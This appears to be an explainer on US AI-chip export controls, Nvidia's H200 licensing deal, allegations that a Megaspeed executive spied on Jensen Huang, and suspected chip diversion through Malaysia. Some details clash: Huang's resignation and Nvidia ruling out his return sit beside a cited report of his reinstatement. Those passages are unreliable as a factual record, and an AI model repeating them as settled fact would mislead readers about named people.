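# The Nvidia espionage allegations and the US chip curbs before the November 2026 Trump-Xi talks in Shenzhen

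## Nvidia, US chip export controls and the road to the Shenzhen meeting

Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs the processors that run much of the world's artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and led it until he resigned on 12 November 2026. Two weeks earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that US intelligence officials believed an executive close to Huang was passing information to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry called the report baseless, and the public evidence for it still comes largely from unnamed officials. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department released a rule against Chinese companies remotely using American AI chips in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen.

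The background to both matters is a four-year US effort to keep the most powerful AI chips from China, and an exception to it that Huang says he negotiated with Trump in person.

### Why the chips matter

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits a huge body of examples. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can run in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), first built for PC graphics, suit the work because each one performs thousands of small calculations at once. AI companies link thousands of these chips in data centres, first to train a model and then to run it for users. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

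US export rules grade chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Some rules also limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, because slow data transfer can hold back a fast processor. "Advanced chips" are AI processors powerful enough to need a US export licence for some destinations or users.

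The US government justifies its controls on advanced chips on military grounds. In the preamble to a rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) argued that large AI models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons and make military planning faster and more accurate, and that nobody can build such models without advanced chips. Nvidia objects to the controls on different grounds, arguing that they harm American industry. In its quarterly filing of 26 August 2026, Nvidia (2026) wrote that its effective exclusion from China's data centre market had helped competitors build up their own developers and customers, and that the controls gave buyers elsewhere a reason to design American chips out of their products.

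### How the controls grew

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or user, or for a given use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on chips. It normally refuses licence applications under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application on its facts. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review standard, without changing which chips need a licence. In 2026 it changed the standard for one of Nvidia's chips.

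The US government imposed the first controls in August 2022, when it told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule covering all chips bound for China above a set performance threshold. The rule included chips made in foreign factories if their makers relied on American technology, software or tools. Almost no manufacturer can make chips that advanced without them, so the rule covered most of the world's production of such chips.

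Nvidia responded by making chips that fell below the limits. BIS then learned that some chips under the threshold could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and in October 2023 it tightened the limits. Nvidia's A800 and H800 now needed licences too. The same rule extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also covered any buyer whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. On paper, a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in a third country.

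In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, in the same document as the remote access rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

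US policy on chip sales to China reversed in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20, one of its less powerful data centre chips, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By August the government was granting H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue. The deal had a weak legal basis. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia also warned that any such request could expose it to lawsuits. Beijing had restricted purchases of the chip, and Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the year to January 2026 reports only about $60 million in H20 sales under those licences, 15% of which is $9 million.

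None of this stopped diversion, in which chips declared for one buyer or country end up with another that could not lawfully have received them. BIS acknowledged this in January 2025, when it described persistent attempts at evasion through intermediaries and shell companies, as well as Chinese efforts to use chips in data centres around the world. A company that rents computing power in this way has remote access, meaning that it uses the chips without possessing them. Controls on shipping chips do not easily cover this.

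### The H200 arrangement

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moved applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States.

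The exporter must certify compliance with a long list of conditions. Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries. Sales to military end users remain prohibited. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before export.

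The easier standard applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips already abroad and for Chinese-owned companies in third countries. As written, the rule therefore gave a Chinese company a better chance of getting a license for H200s to use in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

The government's 25% comes from a proclamation that Trump signed on 14 January 2026, which appears in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation imposes a 25% *ad valorem* duty, a tax on the value of the goods, on imports of certain advanced chips. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) names the H200 among them. News reports describe the 25% in several ways, and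 ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026) mistakenly put it at "25% of the profits".

The United States can use an import duty to charge for H200 exports to China because the chips must first enter the country for testing. Nvidia owes the duty when they arrive. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, research, repairs and several other domestic uses, but these exemptions do not cover chips bound for China. He also ruled out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

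The duty is therefore much closer to a share of revenue than to a share of profit, though strictly it is neither, because a chip's value at the border may differ from the price a Chinese customer pays. On chips worth $100 the duty is $25, whether or not Nvidia makes money on them. A quarter of the gross profit would be $18.75 at the company-wide margin of 75% that Nvidia reported for the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia wrote in August that it had been unable to pass any of the duty on to its customers.

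Approvals far exceeded deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was again part of the reason. It let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August, under its own import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James understood that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which set a tougher standard for Chinese-owned users abroad, although a presumption of denial is not an outright ban. Nvidia's own figures also show few deliveries. Shipments under the programme made up less than 1% of data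 centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or less than about $890 million.

The total number of approvals became public only on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released Commerce Department licence files. The approvals covered nearly 580,000 H200s, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). In August, Nvidia had written of licences for "small amounts", which is hard to reconcile with that total unless most of the approvals came later. To ship all of them within the 50% cap, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.16 million H200s to customers in the United States. Three unnamed people alleged that Kessler pressed Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Kessler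 publicly defended the policy by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in a press release (BIS, 2026).

### Huang and Trump

The best account of how the 25% figure was reached comes from Huang. On 1 December 2026, Huang, who no longer held his job, told members of two House committees that Trump had first asked for 50%. Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15%, the rate in the H20 deal. Trump decided on 25% and Huang accepted. He called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and estimated the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year.

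This is one side's recollection, and Cameron reports that Huang repeatedly could not remember key details of his dealings with the administration during the interview. But the final figure matches the proclamation, and few chief executives get to negotiate the rate with a president.

ABC News described Huang as a close ally of Trump who had advised him on the AI race with China. Before Trump was due to receive Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026, AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO to attend Trump dinner for Xi, source says* (2026) reported that Huang would be at the state dinner, and he did attend. On 29 September he joined Trump in the East Room of the White House for a meeting on AI. ABC News also reported that he attended a luncheon Trump gave that month for leaders of the AI and technology industries. Trump personally owns Nvidia shares, so he had a financial stake in a company whose export licences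 his administration was deciding.

A month after the East Room meeting, Huang was in the news for a different reason.

### Chronology, 29 October to 23 November 2026

The first report of the espionage story appeared on Thursday 29 October, exactly three weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. People often date the story to November, probably because the *New York Times* article of 8 November, which added the claim of an affair, drew so much attention. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) is the source for the dates below of events from 8 to 12 November, except where the entry names another source.

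- 29 October: The *New York Times* publishes its first report on Huang and Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed International.
- 30 October: China's Foreign Ministry calls the reports "baseless".
- 8 November: The *Times* reports that Huang had an affair with Alice Huang; he apologises that weekend for being unfaithful to his wife.
- 9–12 November: Fox Business covers Nvidia's internal investigation of the relationship, in a story by Revell, Kazin and Betz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation*.
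- 11 November: The *Times* reports Nvidia employees' claims of another affair, with an executive who reported directly to Huang.
- 12 November: Huang resigns with immediate effect; Kress becomes interim chief executive and Harvey C. Jones the board's first chairman.
- 16 November: BIS releases the remote access rule.
- 17 November: Nvidia publishes its first quarterly results since Huang's departure.
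- 18 November: News that Nvidia has ruled out Huang's return as chief executive appears in Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026).
- 19 November: The remote access rule takes effect, Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee releases the H200 licence files.
- By 23 November: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discusses the talks in interviews.

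## What US intelligence is reported to have concluded about Huang and a Megaspeed executive

The reason was Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and former senior Megaspeed executive who also goes by Huang Le. She is not related to Jensen Huang. Nearly everything alleged about her comes from anonymous *New York Times* sources describing classified material that outsiders cannot check.

Headlines about a "spy plot" against Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, combine four separate claims: that Alice Huang passed information to Beijing, that she got close to him in order to do so, that he told her something sensitive, and that he knew whom she was working for. Officials could be right about the first claim even if the other three are false.

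### The two New York Times reports

The *Times* published its first report on 29 October, and Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) reproduces a long passage from it. The paper reported that American officials, who already suspected Alice Huang of helping China get round the limits on advanced chips, had concluded that she was a "Chinese intelligence asset". It also reported that surveillance of her had revealed that she had developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang.

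The paper's sources were people briefed on the surveillance, other officials, industry executives and analysts. Those briefed would not give their names because the findings draw on classified intelligence. Such briefings give a summary, and those who attend may never see the messages or recordings behind it. Before the conclusion reached readers, intelligence analysts had interpreted the raw material, briefers had condensed it and sources had retold it.

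It is unclear why the sources talked. Three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi in China, they disclosed surveillance that they said was still going on. Officials who wanted tighter chip controls, or who resented what they saw as Trump's inaction, would have had a reason to disclose it. Such a motive does not make the account wrong, but it could affect which parts of it the sources shared.

A second *Times* report, published on 6 November, added further details, summarised in TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). The *Times* named the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, as the agency for which Alice Huang allegedly spied. It also described a memo about her that had circulated among Trump's top policymakers "last spring", and reported that the electronic surveillance had lasted a year or more. By the next day,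 Moon's *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (2026) had also attributed to US officials a claim that Jensen Huang had been romantically involved with her.

Other newsrooms mostly repeated these claims with attribution. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate* (2026) states that the news agency could not independently confirm the reports of an affair between Huang and a suspected Chinese agent. Because most outlets relied on one newspaper's sources, the number that ran the story adds little to its credibility.

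### Whether Alice Huang passed information to Beijing

This is the claim that the *Times*' sources made most firmly, but "asset" is a loose word. It usually means someone who gives an intelligence service information or help, which could be a recruited agent who takes instructions or a well-connected businesswoman who talks to officials when she is at home. The first is the more serious accusation, and the report of 6 November made it, naming a ministry and describing a recruitment.

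Neither the passage that Slashdot reproduces nor TechSpot's summary of the second report gives an example of what she allegedly passed on. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether Beijing was getting chip specifications or gossip.

According to the second report, Alice Huang belonged to a group of companies and investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang Province that used its connections with Shanghai officials to move from mobile games into data centres. The group had also invested in a cybersecurity subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a major maker of military technology. Such connections would have given Chinese officials ways to reach her, but they are not evidence that she reported to anyone. Many Chinese technology investors probably have similar connections.

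Before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump came closest of any named official to confirming the allegation. On 9 November he said that the FBI was investigating and that he believed Huang "had absolutely no idea that the person in question was a spy", according to Huamani and Chea (2026), in *Alleged spy plot targeting CEO Jensen Huang raises questions about Nvidia's future*. Read literally, the remark means that the Megaspeed executive was a spy, but Trump may only have been repeating the allegation, and he gave no evidence.

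No prosecutor is known to have charged her or anyone else. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges or court filings as of 1 December, and no confirmation of an investigation by the FBI or the Justice Department. However, CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments released details of an investigation into Megaspeed in mid-November. That investigation grew out of suspicions about where Nvidia's chips went, and proof that Megaspeed had diverted chips would not establish that its former executive was a spy.

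The lack of charges is weak evidence in her favour, because a trial can expose intelligence sources and American prosecutors may be unable to bring a Chinese citizen to court. For the same reasons, the public may never see the evidence tested.

China has denied the allegation at least twice. On 30 October, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the reports "baseless and purely slanderous smears against China", ABC News reported. The Straits Times' *Trump says US looking ‘closely’ at report Nvidia CEO is target* (2026) reported that China called the allegation "groundless speculation". *China denies spy plot targeting Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, calls allegations ‘smear’* (Sorace, 2026) reported that Beijing dismissed the story again on 9 November as "groundless" and a "smear". Beijing would presumably have responded in much the same way if the report were true.

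Alice Huang and Megaspeed did not respond to ABC News's requests for comment, but Megaspeed told the *Times* that its "current leadership" was taking the matter "extremely seriously", had retained outside counsel for an internal investigation and had told the US government that it would cooperate. By referring to its "current leadership", Megaspeed distanced itself somewhat from its former executive. In the part of the statement that Slashdot reproduces, the company neither defended her nor accepted the allegations.

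On 12 November Megaspeed repeated its promise to cooperate, in a statement signed by its chairman and chief executive, Tan Yong Pong. The Associated Press called this the company's first statement since the scandal broke, but one had appeared in the *Times* two weeks earlier.

### Whether she got close to Huang on Beijing's behalf

Jensen Huang and Megaspeed's Alice Huang did meet. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a *Times* article reposted by ABS News Service, describes them standing side by side one night in June 2024 at a bar overlooking Taipei, where he and several of Nvidia's major Asian customers toasted the AI industry. Megaspeed began buying Nvidia's chips around then and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth.

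An evening like that could have an innocent explanation or a sinister one. An executive about to spend billions on Nvidia's chips has good commercial reason to befriend Nvidia's chief, and he has good reason to be friendly in return. TechSpot adds that she went to industry conferences and private executive dinners, and knew the leaders of Gigabyte, which assembles supercomputers around Nvidia's chips. Most people in her position would do the same, as would a spy trying to pass as an ordinary executive.

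The size of Megaspeed's purchases surprised many people in the industry because the company had no visible record in the field. That is a reason to ask who was paying for the chips and who would use them. But a company set up to get computing power for Chinese customers would look equally odd whether or not it had anything to do with intelligence.

The case for an intelligence purpose therefore depends heavily on the spring memo. According to TechSpot's summary, the memo said the ministry had recruited her to learn about American AI chips and "possibly" to influence Huang to push for China to get Nvidia's most advanced processors. A memo is better evidence than a source's recollection, because Congress or a court could one day obtain it. But it is probably not independent evidence, since whoever wrote it presumably drew on the same surveillance.

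In this version, her main task was to learn about chips, and she "possibly" also swayed Huang. Headlines that presented him as the target of a plot reversed that emphasis.

The summary gives no date for the recruitment. If the ministry recruited her before she met Huang, she could have sought him out on its behalf. It could also have recruited her later because she already knew him, in which case the friendship began for other reasons. Surveillance that began well after June 2024 might not show whether the recruitment or the friendship came first, unless she or her contacts later talked about it.

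Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who leads the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told the *Times* that Huang is "someone you'd want to influence" because of his power over an important technology. He also said the ministry is interested in technical specifications and in shaping decisions about technology. This makes the memo's account plausible, but Mattis was describing what the ministry generally wants, and nothing in the quoted remarks suggests he had seen the evidence on Alice Huang.

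Nvidia disputes the motive. Its spokesman John Rizzo said that customers do not ask the company to press Washington over its China chip policy, and that Beijing had promoted domestic alternatives and "strictly limited imports of our data center products". A government that was turning Nvidia's chips away did have less reason to run an agent to obtain more of them. But Beijing let in some H200s in August, and it could favour its own chipmakers for most purposes while still wanting some of the best American hardware.

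A better reason for doubt is that Huang already wanted more sales to China. He had spent years pushing Washington to allow them, and Nvidia stood to make a lot of money if he succeeded. His lobbying would look the same with or without a Chinese agent encouraging it, so it is not evidence that she influenced him.

### Whether Huang disclosed anything sensitive

None of the officials in these accounts alleges that he did. The *Times* raised it as a worry on 29 October, saying that Huang had insights into Trump's thinking on chips and that Alice Huang might be gleaning information about Nvidia. Nvidia can guard its chip designs and product plans as trade secrets, but not Trump's likely concessions in the next round of talks. Huang could have learned those without seeing a classified document, and shortly before a summit Beijing might well have found them more useful than a chip specification.

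Nvidia's first replies mainly concerned its dealings with customers. "Jensen's interactions with Ms. Huang are not unusual or unexpected," the company said, adding that "meetings with customers are part of a CEO's job" and that he talks with thousands of customer executives every year. It said that customers like Megaspeed get only routine business information, and that none of this includes sensitive trade secrets or bears on national security. A spokesperson told the AFP news agency the same thing about "regional cloud customers" on 30 October, according to Euronews' *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). Rizzo later added that Nvidia does not share classified information with customers.

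All of this describes Nvidia's policy on what it gives customers. Outsiders cannot tell from it what Huang might have said in a private conversation, and a company spokesperson would have had no way of knowing either.

Huang told Bloomberg on 29 October that his interactions with Alice Huang had "been related to Megaspeed" and that "it was all completely normal and not unusual". He compared them to his dealings with other Chinese customers and executives, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), a repost of the interview.

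That account came into doubt about ten days later. On 9 November, PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026) reported that Huang had acknowledged to Nvidia's board that he had been intimate with a business executive. Neither he nor the company named her. The *Times* identified her as Alice Huang, according to *What we know* (2026), a copy of an explainer on the case. If the *Times* is right, his account to Bloomberg was at best badly incomplete, which makes his statements about what he told her less credible.

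An affair would weaken Nvidia's initial defence that these were ordinary customer meetings, though it would not be evidence of a leak. Huang and the executive would have had conversations that no company record covers. An internal inquiry could check emails, calendars and files that Huang shared, but it would have to rely on his account or hers for anything else.

After the admission, Nvidia's board was investigating whether its chief executive had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The company said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that the inquiry would examine all available information. This November statement covered only what Nvidia had found so far, whereas in October the company had flatly ruled out the passing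 of any security information to customers like Megaspeed.

Huang resigned on 12 November, but CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) later described his reinstatement as president and chief executive. His resignation and reinstatement do not establish what he told the Megaspeed executive.

### Whether Huang knew

Nobody in these accounts has accused Jensen Huang of knowing about any work Alice Huang may have done for Chinese intelligence. He told Bloomberg that the US government had not informed him of its suspicions about her. Nvidia said it was "confident" that the government would tell the company about anyone officials considered a threat to American industry. The company told ABC News that it often receives official updates on "parties and entities of concern" and acts on them.

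If both Huang and the *Times* are right, that confidence was misplaced, because US agencies watched Alice Huang for at least a year, found that she was close to him, and did not warn him. They may have worried that a warning would change how he behaved towards her and so alert her to the surveillance. They may also have been unsure how he would react. In either case, their silence makes his claim of ignorance more believable.

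Trump's statement that Huang had no idea is weaker evidence than it appears, because Trump said he had spoken with Huang and was probably repeating Huang's own denial. Trump was also defending an ally who ran a company in which Trump owned shares.

Huang had some public warning about Megaspeed. The *Times* article that described the evening in Taipei ran in October 2025, under a headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips, and by then the House Select Committee on China was investigating Nvidia's sales in Southeast Asia. A year later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, which suggests that the company had taken the suspicion seriously enough to check.

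Huang could have known that Alice Huang's company was suspected of evading export controls without suspecting that she reported to a spy agency. The dates of their relationship would still matter, because her company's chip purchases were already publicly controversial by October 2025. If he kept up a private relationship with her after that, it would be a serious lapse of judgement even if he knew nothing about espionage. On 12 November, the Associated Press was still describing the details of the affair as unclear.

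### What Trump reportedly knew

In its first report, the *Times* wrote that Trump had been briefed on the intelligence findings roughly a year earlier and "chose not to do anything with the information". It said this was because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales, which were helping the economy and the stock market, and of complicating trade with China. The claim about the briefing is firmer than the claim about his reasons, because someone in the room would know that a briefing took place but would usually have to guess why a president did nothing afterwards.

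Trump's comment is hard to reconcile with this. "I didn't know about the specific thing," he told reporters in Florida on 31 October, according to The Straits Times, before promising to check it out "very closely". He may have been denying that he was briefed at all, or he may have meant that he had heard about Megaspeed or Alice Huang but not about an operation aimed at Jensen Huang. The White House had not answered ABC News' questions when it published its story.

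In the same exchange a reporter asked whether Huang would remain an adviser. Trump said he would like to say yes, "unless we find out something to the contrary", and called Huang "very above board".

If the *Times* has the timing right, the briefing probably came shortly before 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. But the paper's "roughly a year" is loose enough that the announcement could have come first. Huang had lobbied for that decision, so a warning about his relationship with an alleged Chinese agent would have been relevant to it. There is no public evidence that anyone raised the two matters together.

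Afterwards, Trump still took Huang and other technology executives to Beijing in May 2026 to visit Xi, and Huang was a guest at the White House dinner for Xi in September. If Trump had believed the warning and taken it seriously, he would have had good reason to exclude Huang from both events. Perhaps the briefing was vaguer than the *Times*' sources suggested, or perhaps Trump understood it and did not think it mattered. His advisers' conduct is similarly hard to explain if "last spring" means the spring of 2026, because the memo would then have been circulating among them at about the time Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump.

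## How chips are suspected of reaching China through Megaspeed, and how the case was investigated

American officials were investigating Megaspeed's chip purchases long before anyone publicly called Alice Huang a spy. Outsiders can check more of the chip case than of the espionage claim because there are customs records, reporters have visited the buildings, and the US and Singaporean governments have both published accounts of their inquiries. Neither government has announced that any Megaspeed chip reached China.

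### Two ways to serve a Chinese customer

A data centre company in Malaysia can give a Chinese customer access to American chips either by sending them on to China or by keeping them in Malaysia and letting the customer use them over the internet.

To divert servers to China, the company declares that they will stay in Malaysia, keeps them there long enough to satisfy an inspector, and then re-exports them under a false description. In some cases, smugglers have removed the processors from servers after an inspection. Nvidia is badly placed to notice. It sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and server makers, and individual chips become hard to trace inside finished servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

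Nobody knows how many chips travel this way. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses trade and company records, found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That is almost certainly an undercount, because the group included only chips named in the available documents. US prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a pass-through company, according to the research group Epoch AI. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that a Thai company was suspected of helping and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers.

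With remote access, Chinese companies use chips that stay in data centres abroad. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was reportedly working with Aolani Cloud to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Before November 2026, US rules did not ban such rentals outright, but they could still be unlawful if the data centre company was acting on behalf of a Chinese company, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), the investigation that first brought Megaspeed wide attention.

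Inspectors can test for diversion by counting chips, but they cannot detect remote access that way, because a rack of servers looks the same whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou. Nvidia's main defence of Megaspeed, that the chips are all where they should be, therefore addresses only the suspicion of diversion.

There is fairly good evidence that Megaspeed served Chinese customers remotely. A human resources manager at its Singapore office told the New York Times that most of its clients were Chinese, and Bloomberg named Alibaba as one of them in December 2025. Serving them remotely was probably legal if Megaspeed was truly a Singaporean company.

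### Who owned Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of the Bloomberg investigation, 7Road sold its Singapore business about five months after the US chip controls of October 2022. The buyer was Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled. In November 2023, Huang Le sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

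The sale mattered because of the October 2023 rule on ultimate parents. If Megaspeed was still a Chinese company, its purchases were illegal even if every chip remains in Malaysia.

Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China", with no Chinese shareholders. That seems to be right on paper, but the New York Times found that the shell company's address led to an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. The human resources manager said Tan was never at the Singapore office and most of the directors were based in China. A relative of Tan's gave The Straits Times a similar account of where Tan lived.

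Alice Huang apparently still helped to run Megaspeed more than a year after her own firm sold it to Tan. Megaspeed listed her as managing director for its first eight months, then removed her at about the time of the sale. But the US government describes her as the chief executive whom its agents interviewed in June 2025. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as the company's then chief executive, its chairperson and "one of the key controllers".

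None of this proves that Megaspeed was legally Chinese. The ministry describes her as a Hong Kong resident, and the rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on who manages the subsidiary. C4ADS wrote only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. It had helped the *Times* analyse the company's connections, so its view is not wholly independent of the newspaper's.

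The source of the money is just as unclear. Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and reportedly went on to import goods worth about 800 times that amount. A start-up can buy far more than its cash allows if lenders or customers pay in advance, but Megaspeed has not explained who did.

### What the $2 billion measures

Some accounts accuse Megaspeed of smuggling about $2 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The New York Times, the source of that figure, gave it as the value of imports into Malaysia.

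The newspaper used shipping records obtained through ImportGenius, a trade data company. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology that could not legally go to China, worth nearly $2 billion in total. One shipment, on 27 June 2024, contained servers with H800 chips and had a declared value of $25.4 million. Customs values like this one cover whole servers, so the processors alone cost less than the nearly $2 billion total.

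Most of the equipment came from Aivres, a company in San Jose, California, that the corporate data company WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Inspur. In 2023 the US government put Inspur on its entity list for supporting China's military, which bars American companies from selling to it without a licence. Legal experts told the *Times* that Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is an American company. Each of its sales of restricted chips to a former Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia may therefore have been lawful. Aivres was also due to supply the ByteDance project.

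US officials suspected that "some of the chips" had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to three people who spoke to the *Times*. Other accounts were less cautious. Four days after the article appeared, Senator Tom Cotton called it "yet another case of diversion" in a letter whose only source on Megaspeed was the article (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). When Bain Capital's data centre business removed Megaspeed as a tenant, Tom's Hardware reported that the company had allegedly spent roughly $2 billion on processors for illicit distribution. That figure was the value of everything Megaspeed had imported over a year, only some of which officials suspected had gone on to China.

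Bloomberg's total, which also measures imports, is larger. Using customs data for Malaysia and Indonesia, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell series, Nvidia's newest at the time.

The longer period and the second country may not fully explain the gap between the two totals. According to Crypto News Navigator, which summarised Bloomberg's findings, Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. That would put more than $2.3 billion of purchases within the year for which the *Times* counted less than $2 billion. Either much of the hardware went to Indonesia or the *Times*' records were incomplete. Neither Bloomberg nor the *Times* has published an estimate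 of how many Megaspeed chips reached China.

### The evidence of diversion

The suspicion that chips reached China through Megaspeed rests mainly on boxes an American official saw in 2024 and a later mismatch between imports and data centres.

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park, in the Malaysian state of Johor, because of concerns about how much the company was buying. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in boxes, according to three people familiar with the inspection. Boxed chips worry inspectors because a smuggler can show them to an official and ship them out soon afterwards. But deliveries had begun only that summer and had reached about $1 billion in three months, and a new company could easily receive servers faster than it could install them.

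Bloomberg reported the mismatch a year later. Epoch AI reads its reporting as insinuating that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. This may be the stronger evidence, because a gap of that size is hard to explain by slow installation. Still, the missing chips could have been in Indonesia or in storage, particularly if the company had rushed to buy before the May deadline. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

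Nvidia denies that any chips are missing. It told the *Times* in October 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed several times, most recently that week, and "found no evidence of diversion". In December it told Bloomberg that all the chips were accounted for on site. Nvidia's count deserves some weight because it has inspected the sites, which outside reporters have not done, but it also sold the chips and has not published the count. Its description of Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud" is hard to reconcile with 136,000 chips.

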